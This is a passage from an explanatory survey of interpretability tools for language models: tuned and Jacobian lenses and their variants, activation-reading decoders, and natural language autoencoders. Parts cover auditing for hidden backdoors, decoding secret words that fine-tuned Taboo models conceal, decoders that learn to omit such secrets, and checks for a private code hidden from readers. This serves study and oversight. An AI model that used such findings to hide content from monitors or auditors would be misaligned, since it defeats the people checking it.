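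Belrose and colleagues checked this on Pythia 12B, which has 143 evenly spaced public snapshots from its training. For each multiple-choice question, they found the earliest snapshot after which the model's answer no longer changed. They then computed the rank correlation between that point and the prediction depth in the finished model. With the tuned lens, the correlation was positive on all 11 reported tasks and higher than with the logit lens on eight of them. The table shows five of the tasks, including the three where the logit lens gave the higher correlation.

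| Task | What the model decides | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PiQA | Which of two ways to do something would work | 0.660 | 0.620 | 76.1% |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence answers a question | 0.409 | −0.099 | 53.0% |
| WinoGrande | Which of two nouns fits a blank | 0.517 | 0.537 | 63.9% |
| MNLI | Whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither | 0.395 | 0.435 | 40.4% |
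| RTE | Whether one sentence implies another | 0.156 | 0.347 | 60.0% |

The logit lens's advantage was small on WinoGrande and MNLI but large on RTE. Its worst result was a correlation of −0.340 on QQP, where the task is to judge whether two questions mean the same thing. The tuned lens's correlation on QQP was 0.585.

An example counts as learned here once the model's answer stops changing, whether or not it is right. On QNLI the model did little better than chance, so "learned" there means only that its guess had stopped changing. Even so, the lens's training didn't use the earlier snapshots, so the correlations are some evidence that the depth at which a readout settles reflects a real property of the example.

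### When the best map skips a step

The main objection to the tuned lens is that it is trained to match the model's final output, so its map at a given layer can score well by inferring the answer from early cues before the model has computed it.

A toy model with no normalization has two tokens, "Mars" and "red", whose rows in the unembedding matrix are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The prompt is a question about the color of the fourth planet from the sun. By the middle layer, the model has identified the planet, and the hidden vector is (2, 0). The later layers look up the color and add (−2, 2), so the final vector is (0, 2).

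At the middle layer, the logit lens gives "Mars" 88% and "red" 12%. This is accurate, because the layer contains the planet but not yet its color. But the model's output gives "red" 88%, so the KL divergence between the output and the lens's reading is about 2.2 bits. Training would reduce this divergence to zero by finding a matrix that swaps the two axes. The tuned lens would then return "red" at a layer that contains only "Mars".

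The same matrix fixed the Paris example, where the middle and last layers stored the same word along different axes. Here the two layers store different words. In both cases the middle vector lies on one axis and the final vector on the other, and the training loss depends only on where they lie. Skipping a step of reasoning therefore lowers the loss as much as correcting a basis mismatch does.

In real text, "Mars" doesn't always lead to "red", since another question might be about the number of its moons. But a middle layer also holds information about what the question asks for, and a matrix can add the two contributions together. Suppose training has arrived at these scores:

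| Content of the middle layer | "red" | "blue" | "two" | "one" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planet is Mars | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The question asks for a color | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The readout ranks "red" first, although no layer so far has retrieved the color of Mars. The association comes from the translator, which learned it from the model's outputs during training. A reader might conclude that the model had already computed the answer by the middle layer, when that layer held only the clues.

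How often this happens depends on how much of the later layers' computation an affine map can imitate. Gurnee and colleagues cite work by Hernandez and colleagues, who derived linear maps for single relations, such as one from "Miles Davis" to "trumpet". So a linear map can sometimes retrieve a fact. But a translator uses one matrix for every kind of text, so it probably captures common associations better than rare ones.

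A tuned lens translator can make word lists more coherent even when the vectors it decodes are meaningless. Belrose and colleagues took the main output directions of the attention weights in a small Pythia model, decoded each into a list of top words, and scored how closely related the words in each list were. With the logit lens, the real weights scored 0.116 on average and randomly shuffled weights scored 0.070. With the tuned lens, the real weights scored 0.167 and the shuffled weights 0.116, as high as the real weights had scored with the logit lens. The gap between real and shuffled weights, which is the better measure of what a lens reveals, grew only from 0.047 to 0.051.

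Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) raised the objection well before the Jacobian lens existed. *Do Llamas Work in English?* studied whether Llama 2 uses English as an intermediate step when it works in other languages. When the model translated the French "fleur" into Chinese, the logit lens showed the English word "flower" in the middle layers. They decided against the tuned lens because its training would map such English states to the final Chinese word and "optimize away" the signal they were looking for.

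Gurnee and colleagues made the same point in 2026, calling the training objective "correlational rather than causal" and reporting that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the output. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* explains the problem in terms of linear regression. A map fitted from middle-layer vectors to final-layer ones gives the best guess of what the model will represent at the end, given what it represents now. If "basketball" in a middle layer usually leads later layers to compute some related idea, the map's output will include that idea as well.

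### The case for predicting the output

If the purpose of the lens is to estimate the coming output, "red" is the right readout in the Mars example and "Mars" would be a mistake. The documentation of the software, FAR and EleutherAI's *Tuned Lens*, describes this purpose. It says that the lens lets a user skip the last few layers and see "the best prediction that can be made" from the residual stream at that point. Someone who wants to save computation by stopping early, or to know how soon an answer becomes predictable, needs exactly this. (Belrose and colleagues also used the readouts to detect prompt injections, instructions hidden in a model's input.)

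Some evidence also supports the lens designers' assumption that layers gradually improve a prediction. In Pythia 6.9B, Belrose and colleagues compared what each layer adds with the direction that would most quickly increase the model's error. At every layer, the addition pointed at least slightly away from that direction at least 95% of the time. The alignment was weak, with a cosine similarity never above 0.05 in magnitude, but much stronger than for random vectors. Because it was weak, layers could also be doing a lot of other work, such as working out which planet is fourth from the sun.

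The tuned lens also does not always predict the model's final answer. Belrose and colleagues gave several models example questions with wrong answers before asking a new one. For most models and tasks, the lens was more accurate at some middle layer than the model's final output was. In BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, the lens's accuracy on one task peaked at about 0.40 to 0.45 in an early layer, while the final answers were no better than chance. If the lens had only predicted the final output, it would have given the same wrong answers.

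*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* reports a similar result for newer models, including Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4. The models processed sequences from an artificial random process whose correct next-token probabilities were known. In early to middle layers, a lens trained on the model's own output gave predictions closer to those probabilities than the model's final output was. The paper suggests that the model forms a nearly optimal prediction and later layers move away from it, perhaps because of tendencies learned in pretraining.

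Both results also fit a less interesting explanation. A translator learns what usually follows from a given middle-layer state. If the later layers do something unusual, because of misleading examples or an artificial process, the lens will return what would normally have followed. The readout could then be more accurate than the output even if the model never formed the better prediction. Deciding between these explanations would require intervening on the vectors. Belrose and colleagues did intervene on them, using a method they call causal basis extraction, but they did so to compare the directions that influence the lens's output with those that influence the model's.

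The defense therefore works for claims about prediction, but not for the claim that a model "had decided on red" by some layer, which is about the model's own computation. Belrose and colleagues call these readouts "latent predictions", which makes the two kinds of claim easy to confuse.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

The 2023 results are for models that are now several generations old. More recent studies mostly either use the tuned lens to follow predictions through a network or compare it with other lenses. *LLM Microscope* (2025), for example, describes it alongside the logit lens in a study of what can be learned from a model's internals about whether its answer is correct.

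*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* studies four models, the newest being Llama 3 8B, using the tuned lenses that Belrose's team released. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of the top readouts at the first layer but only about a third of the final predictions. The paper interprets these common tokens as statistical guesses that the model makes before it has gathered enough context.

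The training objective is another possible explanation. When a lens can extract nothing useful from a layer, it gets the lowest average KL divergence by outputting the average of the model's outputs, which ranks common words first. Gurnee and colleagues found signs of this in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers. The tuned lens's matrix did almost nothing there, and the lens outperformed the logit lens because of its constant, which is the same for every prompt. At such layers, a readout of "the" may be little evidence of what the model is doing.

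*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* includes two checks for bias in the lens. In the first, common tokens had about the same probability in the readouts as in the final output, but a lens that always returned the average output would also pass this check. The second is more convincing. The researchers trained a lens with 1,000 times fewer updates from the most common token, and that token still dominated the early readouts. This makes it less likely that the pattern comes from the token's frequency in the lens's training data, although it doesn't show that the model itself was making a provisional prediction.

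The forum post *Latent reasoning sprint 1 tuned lens and logit lens on CODI* applies the tuned lens to CODI, a model that carries out intermediate reasoning steps in hidden vectors instead of written text. Translators trained on those hidden vectors did worse than translators trained on ordinary text tokens. The post takes this to mean that the hidden vectors stay close to the geometry of text. The amount of data may also matter, since one of the post's lenses was trained on only 500 math problems, while Belrose and colleagues used 66 million tokens.

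Researchers now favor the tuned lens less for finding intermediate steps, though it can still reveal some, especially when they decode what one part of a layer adds instead of the whole residual stream. In the model that completes "It was the best of times", *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* decoded one component at layer 5 as "opposite", a plausible step from "best" to "worst". But Gurnee and colleagues found the tuned lens less useful than the logit lens for inspecting internal computation, and Barez and colleagues describe both as mainly ways to estimate the next token. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), which compares models before and after fine-tuning to find hidden backdoors, says that Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens because the tuned lens skips intermediate steps.

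## The Jacobian lens and its revisions

The tuned lens can skip steps because it is trained to predict the model's output. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic proposed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which is not trained to do this. They measured how small changes to a middle layer's vector affect what the model computes afterwards, averaged the effects over many texts, and used the average as the lens's matrix.

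### From a nudge to a matrix

A Jacobian is a table of slopes for a function with several numerical inputs and outputs. Each entry is the rate at which one output changes as one input changes.

In the earlier Paris example, the middle layer stores Paris as (0, 2), the later layers swap the two axes, and the final vector is (2, 0). Adding 0.01 to either entry of the middle vector adds 0.01 to the other entry of the final vector. Dividing these changes by 0.01 gives the slopes, which form a matrix J with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). The slopes alone are enough to correct the basis mismatch, because multiplying (0, 2) by J gives (2, 0), which decodes to "Paris" at 88%.

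In a transformer, the vector at position t affects the final vector at t and, through attention, the final vectors at later positions. Gurnee and colleagues average over all of these:

J(l) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t) over texts, positions t, and positions t′ ≥ t

The fraction is the Jacobian for one pair of positions. The lens replaces all the later layers with this one matrix and then applies the model's own decoding step:

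J-lens at layer l = softmax(norm(J(l) h(l)) × W)

If J is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the formula becomes the logit lens. The comparison also helps explain why the logit lens works late in a model. At t′ = t, the final vector is h(l) plus whatever the later layers add, so its Jacobian is the identity plus the derivatives of those additions, and the logit lens keeps only the identity. Near the end of the model, few additions remain, and the two lenses closely agree.

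For t′ later than t, the identity term is absent because the vector can reach those positions only through attention. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* attributes most of the J-lens's measured gain over the logit lens to the inclusion of these later positions, because versions restricted to the current position did only mildly better than the logit lens. In the review's example, "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model looks up "basketball" at the word "Jordan", although "basketball" is an unlikely next word there. A lens that accounts for later outputs is more likely to show it.

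The J-lens matrix J has no accompanying constant vector. In the toy model whose later layers add (0, 2) on every prompt, that addition has zero derivative, so J is the identity. The J-lens therefore gives "Paris" 73% at the middle layer, although the model answers "the". A tuned lens would learn the constant and return "the". The J-lens predicts the model's answer less accurately here, but it better describes what the middle layer holds.

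### Why the slopes need averaging

A single prompt's Jacobian mixes up what a piece of content generally disposes the model to say and what this prompt happens to use it for. Suppose one direction in a middle layer stands for Mars, and increasing it by 1 changes three tokens' scores as follows:

| What the text goes on to do | Share of texts | "Mars" | "red" | "two" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the planet | 60% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
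| Give its color | 20% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Give its number of moons | 20% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

On a question about color, the prompt's own Jacobian would decode the Mars direction as "red". The average Jacobian ranks "Mars" first, which is the decoding we want for a layer that represents the planet but not its color.

This protection depends on the texts naming a thing more often than they state any one fact about it. If most of them gave the planet's color, the average would also return "red".

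The review gives a second reason the J-lens should skip fewer steps than the tuned lens. A Jacobian measures what would change if the model represented "basketball" slightly more strongly. The review argues that such a small change cannot trigger further nonlinear processing, so the lens picks up only the content itself.

That argument holds only when the further processing is nonlinear. When a linear map can retrieve a fact, such as the instrument a musician plays, the slope already includes the retrieved answer, and only averaging over other contexts can weaken it.

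### The algorithm and its cost

Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, sampled to resemble the data that models are trained on. Their procedure uses the backward pass, the same routine that computes slopes during ordinary training:

1. Run the model on one text and store the vectors at every layer.
2. Add up the i-th entry of the final vectors over all positions, then run a backward pass from that sum. This gives its slope with respect to every number at every layer.
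3. Average those slopes over the positions where the change could occur. The result is row i of the text's matrix, for all layers at once.
4. Repeat this for every entry, then average the matrices over all texts.

Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so a change has no effect on earlier positions and the condition t′ ≥ t is met automatically. Step 2 sums the effects on later positions instead of averaging them, but this changes only the matrix's overall scale, which normalization cancels.

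Computing the Jacobian lens takes one backward pass per text for each entry of the vector. With 1,000 texts and vectors of 5,000 entries, that is 5 million backward passes, though a computer can run many of them at once. The lens uses little text, 128,000 tokens compared with about 66 million for the tuned lens.

According to the review, a lens computed from ten texts is almost as good as one computed from 1,000, and even a single text gives a respectable lens. The review's replication on Qwen 3.6 27B used 25 texts and skipped the first four tokens of each, where the vectors were unusually large. For a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, computing a lens from four texts took about an hour on eight H200 GPUs. *Jacobian Lens* is a collection of downloadable lenses for open models, made with Anthropic's library.

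Reading a vector then takes one matrix multiplication per layer, plus the decoding step. *Anthropic's J-Lens*, an engineering analysis of the computation this requires, found that monitoring a model while it writes adds almost no overhead if the lens scores only a small set of tokens.

On Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues measured effects on the next-to-last layer by default, because including the last layer sometimes added noise. They also tried using medians instead of means, holding attention patterns fixed, and excluding some positions. The results were fairly similar, so the lens doesn't seem to depend on one particular choice of settings.

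### What survives the average

An average of many Jacobians need not behave like any one of them. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) show this for four open models by comparing how strongly the average and the individual Jacobians stretch vectors. They then work out which directions the averaging favors.

Take a direction v of length 1 in a middle layer. The length of Jv, which is how strongly the lens responds to v, is a product of three numbers:

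length of Jv = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

The first, the magnitude a(v), is the average size of the effect that a small change along v has on the final vectors. The second, the lag coherence ρ_τ(v), runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the effects at successive later positions line up. The third, the context coherence ρ_c(v), measures how well the effects line up across different texts.

The formula follows from averaging the effect in two stages, first over positions and then over texts. Lag coherence is the effect's average length after the first stage divided by its average length before averaging. Context coherence is its length after the second stage divided by its average length after the first. When we multiply the average length before averaging by the two coherences, the other lengths cancel, leaving the length of Jv.

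For example, suppose a change along v adds (1, 0) to the final vectors in half of all texts and (−1, 0) in the other half. Its magnitude and lag coherence are both 1, but the average effect is (0, 0), so its context coherence is 0. The lens would miss this direction, even though it has a large effect in every text. An instruction such as "today is opposite day", an example from Ostrow and colleagues, could turn many features into directions of this kind.

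Averaging over positions similarly favors content that persists, such as a document's topic, over content that changes from word to word, such as parts of speech. Ostrow and colleagues propose variants called ω-J-lenses, which weight successive positions by a wave of a chosen frequency to pick out faster-changing content.

They tested the theory on two-layer transformers trained to predict sequences generated by three hidden states, each moving around a ring. They varied how long each state persisted and how fast it moved, and used the theory to predict the order in which the lens would rank the states. The lens followed the predicted order in nearly every case. The tests of context coherence were noisier, and the transformers treated the least consistent state much more consistently than the theory predicted.

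Ostrow and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only toy models. The product formula is an identity, so it needs no testing, but it can't be used to determine whether the concepts that matter in a large model have high coherence. Their version of the average also begins at the next token, whereas the original includes the current one.

### J-lens vectors and the J-space

Multiplying a token's row of the unembedding matrix by J gives a direction in the middle layer, called the token's J-lens vector. In the Paris example, the row (1, 0) becomes (0, 1), the axis along which the middle layer stores Paris. Apart from normalization, a token's score in the readout is the dot product of its J-lens vector with the layer's vector. Researchers can add, remove or swap these directions to test whether the model uses them.

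A model has more tokens than its vectors have dimensions, so J-lens vectors can usually be combined in many ways to produce the same middle-layer vector. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only sparse combinations, usually of at most 25 J-lens vectors, with no negative coefficients. They call the set of all such combinations the J-space. A middle-layer vector's J-space component is the nearest point in this set, and the remainder is the difference between the two.

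Suppose a layer has two dimensions and the J-lens vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If we allow only one vector at a time, the J-space consists of three rays from the origin. The point in the J-space nearest to (3, 1) is (3, 0), which leaves a remainder of (0, 1). The J-space component accounts for nine tenths of the squared length of (3, 1).

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, J-lens vectors explain a far smaller share of the variance. Gurnee and colleagues added J-lens vectors one at a time until the next one improved the approximation less than a random direction would. In the middle layers, the median stopping point was about 25 vectors. Together they explained at most 10% of the variance beyond what random directions explained.

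*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article with its own small experiments, warns that this figure does not mean the J-space takes up a tenth of the model's dimensions, and that variance does not measure information. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction selected by Jacobian averaging can explain an arbitrarily large or small share of the variance, because variance depends on how much the content varies, while the lens depends on the effects of changing it. The J-space can therefore explain a small share of the variance and still have most of the influence on some answers, as Gurnee and colleagues' interventions suggest. But more than nine tenths of the variation remains undescribed, so a coverage claim would need separate evidence that the rest doesn't matter.

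Gurnee and colleagues also found that the multilayer perceptrons in the middle layers amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. They take this as a sign that the model broadcasts J-space content to many later components. But some of the amplification may come from the method, because the averaging favors directions with large effects later in the model.

The number of active J-lens vectors also doesn't measure how many ideas Claude is representing. After Claude had read only the word "shark", the readout already contained "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". In lists of 80 related words, nearly all the words appeared in the readout by the time Claude had read the first few. In lists of unrelated words, the readout at any comma contained only about six of the words already read, even counting every middle layer. So "whale" in a readout may mean only that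 Claude is representing sea animals in general.

### What the construction misses

A slope describes only very small changes. Suppose a piece of content has no effect on a later layer until its amount passes 1, and then has a strong effect. If the amount stays below 1 in almost all the texts used to build the lens, the average slope will be close to zero. The lens will then barely register the content on the rare prompt where its amount is 3 and it determines the answer. Averaging also hides content whose effects differ between texts, as in the example with (1, 0) and (−1, 0).

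The vocabulary also limits the lens, which has one direction per token. On a prompt whose unspoken intermediate was "photosynthesis", the best J-lens result Gurnee and colleagues got was "phot". A reader who sees "prompt" and "injection" as separate entries has to realize that they belong together. The review points out that many models split numbers into digits, so a model could represent twenty-two without having a token for it. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) combined J-lens directions into measures of several kinds of uncertainty, but had to drop every term longer than one token.

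The tokenizer therefore partly determines what can appear in a readout. Qwen's vocabulary has single Chinese tokens for phrases such as "what does it mean", and the review's replication found these tokens in readouts for ambiguous sentences. An English-language model might represent the same thing but have no single token for it that could appear in the readout.

Even a complete list of concepts would leave out how they relate. A readout with "dog", "bites" and "man" doesn't show who bit whom. Gurnee and colleagues call this a "bag of concepts" and think the model may well impose more structure than the lens shows. They also report that they can't make sense of some middle-layer readouts and don't know why.

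In roughly the first third of the layers, most readouts are noise. Either these layers contain little that the model could put into words, or the average Jacobian fails to decode it. An experiment that didn't use the J-lens offers some evidence that the boundary exists in the model itself. Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country's input vector with a mixture of two countries' vectors and varied the proportions. In early layers, the resulting vector changed smoothly with the mixture. From about layer 38 out of 100, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them. This shows that the model's processing changes at that depth, but the earlier layers could still contain readable concepts.

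### Concepts longer than one token

Gurnee and colleagues tried two extensions for longer words and phrases. For the template lens, they had Claude write short passages that would naturally continue with each of about 12,700 common words. They averaged the model's vectors at the end of each word's passages, subtracted the average for the other words, and corrected for how the vectors' entries vary together. This gives a direction for each word, however many tokens it has. On the prompts where the J-lens returned "black" and "phot", the template lens returned "blackmail" and "photosynthesis".

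The justification comes from Stein's lemma, which says that if a function depends only on normally distributed inputs, its average slope equals the coefficients of a linear regression on them. Under those conditions, the template lens would approximate the J-lens. But transformer vectors are far from normally distributed, and the output also depends on the vectors at other positions. Regression coefficients reflect correlations with those other vectors, unlike average slopes. This may be why the template lens sometimes skips ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

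The oracle lens uses a trained model to propose short phrases whose directions add up to an approximation of the vector, so it doesn't need a list of words in advance. For code with a bug, one phrase was "delete keys while iterating", which describes the bug better than any single token could. The lens requires training two extra models. On Claude Haiku 4.5, its phrases explained 31% of the variance after rescaling.

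### The R-lens changes the backward pass

The R-lens keeps the J-lens's averaging and readout formula but computes slopes differently in the backward pass, using three rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method for dividing a network's output among its inputs. The post *R-lens* suggests that errors may build up as the backward pass moves through many layers, which would make the J-lens worst in the early ones.

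- Normalization divides a vector by its size. The first rule treats that size as a constant.
- Many models use a function called SiLU, which multiplies a number z by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on z. The second rule treats the factor as a constant.
- Where a layer multiplies two signals together, the third rule gives each signal half of the usual slope.

A small calculation shows why this can help. At z = 2, SiLU returns 1.76 and its slope is 1.09. The J-lens multiplies slopes by the vector itself, so it gives 1.09 × 2 = 2.18, which is too large. Fixing the factor at 0.88 gives the correct output, 0.88 × 2 = 1.76. Similarly, when a layer multiplies 2 by 3, the ordinary slopes are 3 and 2. Multiplying each slope by its own input gives 6, for a total of 12, which is twice the true product. Halving the slopes gives 6. For normalization, multiplying the ordinary slopes by the vector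 gives zero, because making a vector longer doesn't change its normalized form.

The rules leave the model's outputs unchanged, so *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a set of lenses for open models, offers the J-lens and R-lens as matched pairs that differ only in their slopes. However, an R-lens matrix no longer measures the true effect of a small change.

The post tested both lenses on open models by counting how often a known intermediate concept appeared in the top ten. The R-lens gave no improvement on the smallest model of either type tested, but it beat the J-lens on all the others. The gain was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. Most of the examples show the same concept appearing earlier:

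| Token being read | Concept | R-lens | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sushi" | "Japan" | Layer 2 | Layer 14 |
| "Jordan" (after "Michael") | "basketball" | Layer 4 | Layer 20 |
| "aganst" | "against" | Layer 4 | Never at this position |

The R-lens also produced far fewer meaningless tokens in early layers. On most of the models, ablating the R-lens's directions reduced accuracy more than ablating the J-lens's did. The post concludes that early layers contain verbalizable concepts that the J-lens failed to decode.

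This is probably right in part, since a reading of "against" at a misspelled word is hard to dismiss as noise. The "sushi" example is less clear, because the vector at that position in layer 2 is still mostly a code for the word "sushi", and a map built from average effects could turn that code into "Japan" before the model has looked up the country. The ablation result doesn't rule this out, because removing the "Japan" direction at that depth may also remove part of "sushi". The R-lens could therefore bring back a mild form of the tuned lens's problem in the layers where it improves most on the J-lens.

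### The J++ lens discards noisy contexts

The J-lens gives equal weight to every position in its texts, although some positions contribute very noisy slopes. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, address this with the J++ lens. They cluster similar vectors at each layer, compute a separate Jacobian for each cluster, and combine the Jacobians using learned weights. In practice the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readouts. The J++ lens also uses the R-lens's backward pass and filters spurious tokens out of the finished readout. Each layer still has a single matrix, so the J++ lens can directly replace the J-lens.

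Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that it finds intermediate concepts more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens across their tests. They present the work as preliminary, like results a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

Two of the changes could make readouts more plausible without making them more faithful. Discarding clusters because their readouts look poor favors contexts in which the model's content is easy to name. A list full of fragments is a sign that the lens isn't decoding that layer well, so filtering out spurious tokens removes a useful warning and might make the list look trustworthy even when the decoding is just as bad.

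### Does it work in small open models?

Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with large production models and say they don't know how their findings depend on size. The review's replication on a 27-billion-parameter model shows that the main effects are not confined to Claude, but that model is still fairly large.

*J-Space* applies the J-lens to Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens shows "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. The J-lens shows "spiders" at layer 21, ranks it first from layers 22 to 24, and then shows "legs" and "claws". This order makes sense, and the concept appears several layers earlier than with the logit lens, but this is only one prompt, chosen as an illustration.

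Results on GPT-2 are much worse. The replication attempt *J-Lens* found that, on one of its measures, the method performed worse than the logit lens in all 11 layers. Refitting the lens on 150 texts instead of 30 barely changed the result.

Small size is one possible explanation, and it fits the R-lens's lack of improvement on the smallest models. But GPT-2 dates from 2019, and newer models also differ from it in training data, architecture and vocabulary. Anyone using the lens on a small model should first test it on that model with prompts whose intermediate steps are known.

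## Decoders that describe activations in sentences

A lens produces a list of words, which can't show how those words relate, such as who bit whom. Some researchers therefore use a language model as the decoder and have it describe activations, a model's internal vectors, in sentences. This decoder can express much more than a lens, but it also learned facts about the world in training, so its descriptions can include correct information that the vector doesn't contain.

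### Inserting a vector into a second prompt

The original version, *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024), needs no training. It runs a model on a source prompt and copies the vector from one layer and position. It then runs the same model, or a related one, on a second prompt that contains a placeholder, replaces the placeholder's vector with the copied one, and lets the model continue the text.

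The second prompt determines what the method extracts. A prompt such as "lamp → lamp; seven → seven; ?" makes the model likely to output the word that the vector represents. Such prompts recovered the source model's next token better than the logit lens and a regression-based tuned lens did from layer 10 upward, on all four models in the study. Another prompt elicits a description. For the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales", it produced "Country in the United Kingdom" from the first two layers, a royal title from layer 4 and a short biography of Diana from layer 6.

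The vector may only identify Diana, and the layers that run after the insertion may supply the rest of the biography. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that this later computation can add information. When they inserted a company's vector into a prompt about its CEO, the method found the right name 47.8% of the time, compared with 5.0% for a linear probe. Part of this gap may come from the model retrieving the CEO's name during the second run, which a probe cannot do.

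Researchers check the output against known answers, but the scoring is generous. In tests like the CEO one, an example counts as correct if the answer appears after insertion at any layer. If each of 32 layers had an independent 2% chance of producing the answer by luck, at least one would do so 48% of the time. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) compared this scoring with a single insertion. Accuracy at naming an athlete's sport fell from 73% to 16%, although the single-insertion test also used one source layer instead of averaging over 15.

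### Decoders trained to answer questions

Training makes the decoder much better at this task. LatentQA, a method by Pan and colleagues, fine-tunes a language model to answer questions about vectors inserted into it. The training conversations include an instruction that determines the answer, such as telling an assistant to discuss quantum mechanics. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) added other training tasks, including predicting the text around a vector. The paper demonstrated the method on a model trained to play Taboo by hinting at a secret word without saying it. Given the model's vectors and a question, the decoder answered that the word was "tree".

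*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) compared several decoders on short texts. Each decoder received the vector at a text's last token and answered one question about the main idea and one about a detail. The table gives some of the average scores, where 1 is perfect. SelfIE, like Patchscopes, inserts vectors into a prompt and requires no training.

| Decoder | Vectors from Llama-3.1-8B | Vectors from Mistral-Small-24B |
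|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| SelfIE | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Activation Oracles | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| LatentQA | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Zhao and colleagues' two-stage method | 0.62 | 0.64 |

When a question-answering decoder answers incorrectly, a reader can't tell whether it failed to extract the information or lost it while composing the answer. The two-stage method separates these steps. One model reconstructs the source text from the vector without seeing the question, and another answers from the reconstruction alone, which the reader can inspect. The method has an advantage on the test, however, because the grading model also supplied the training rewards. More than a third of the reconstructions from Llama's vectors were also highly repetitive.

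### Answers that come from the decoder

A high score on questions with known answers does not show that the decoder got those answers from the vector. Li and colleagues tested decoders on tasks such as naming a country's currency. A decoder trained on LatentQA data averaged 64% when given Llama 3's vectors. Llama 3 itself also averaged 64% when given only the original text.

They then trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the vectors and gave only that reconstruction to ordinary Llama 3, which did at least as well as the trained decoder on four of the six tasks. A decoder could therefore succeed by recovering the prompt and answering from its own knowledge, a problem known as text inversion. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) gives this as one reason such decoders are hard to evaluate.

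Li and colleagues trained target models on biographies of invented people to separate the target's knowledge from the decoder's. In one version, they shuffled attributes such as country and favorite food so that a person's name gave no clue to them. The trained decoder got 0% to 8% right, depending on the attribute. Its answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the target had learned, which suggests that it was guessing from the names.

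Another version also used invented attributes, and both the trained decoder and Patchscopes scored 0% on all of them. That result is weaker evidence, because a decoder would have difficulty producing a made-up word it was never trained on.

In the reverse experiment, Li and colleagues trained the decoder on the invented facts and used it to read vectors from a target model that had not been trained on those facts. A faithful decoder should have scored zero, but this one reported attributes that matched the invented facts 12% to 45% of the time. Some of these matches may have been lucky guesses, since the decoder may have learned only about ten possible values for each attribute.

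A trained decoder can also learn to omit information that is present in the activations. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained decoders on vectors from Taboo models and expected each to specialize in its own model's secret. In the clearest case, a decoder trained on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time, and decoders trained on models with other secrets named it 71% of the time. Decoders trained on a model with the same secret named it only 35% of the time. Probes could still detect the word inside these decoders, even when it was missing from their answers. Training a decoder on a suspect model could therefore make the decoder worse at finding that model's secret, which matters for auditors.

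### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) requires neither questions nor known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced it at Anthropic, which also uses it to audit models before release. An NLA has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a vector in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training reduces the average of

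‖h − R(z)‖²

where h is the original vector scaled to length 1, z is the description, and R(z) is the rebuilt vector. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions with a smaller error more likely.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained, which is one minus the ratio of this error to the error from always guessing the average vector. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA gives 0.15, the fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. Their NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

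The formula does not require z to be readable. Untrained copies of the model wrote nonsense when given a vector, so the team first trained both parts on text written by Claude Opus 4.5. Claude saw each source passage and guessed what a model reading it would be thinking about. During the main training, a penalty kept the verbalizer's output close to the style of Claude's text.

The descriptions could still work as a private code between the two parts. To test for this, the team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The rebuilt vectors got only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

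The team also turned verbalizers into question-answering decoders and found that these decoders' fabrications were harder to spot because they could be built around the question. Rewording a question could shift scores by about 10%. When asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, one decoder produced a fabricated explanation about memorable brand names.

### How much the descriptions invent

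NLA descriptions often get the topic right and the details wrong. One description for a passage about Korean historical records named a source that does not appear in the passage. The forum post *how robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that claims from Anthropic's Opus 4.6 NLA were plausible 64% of the time for themes, 28% for named entities and 24% for details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading descriptions for their themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several positions.

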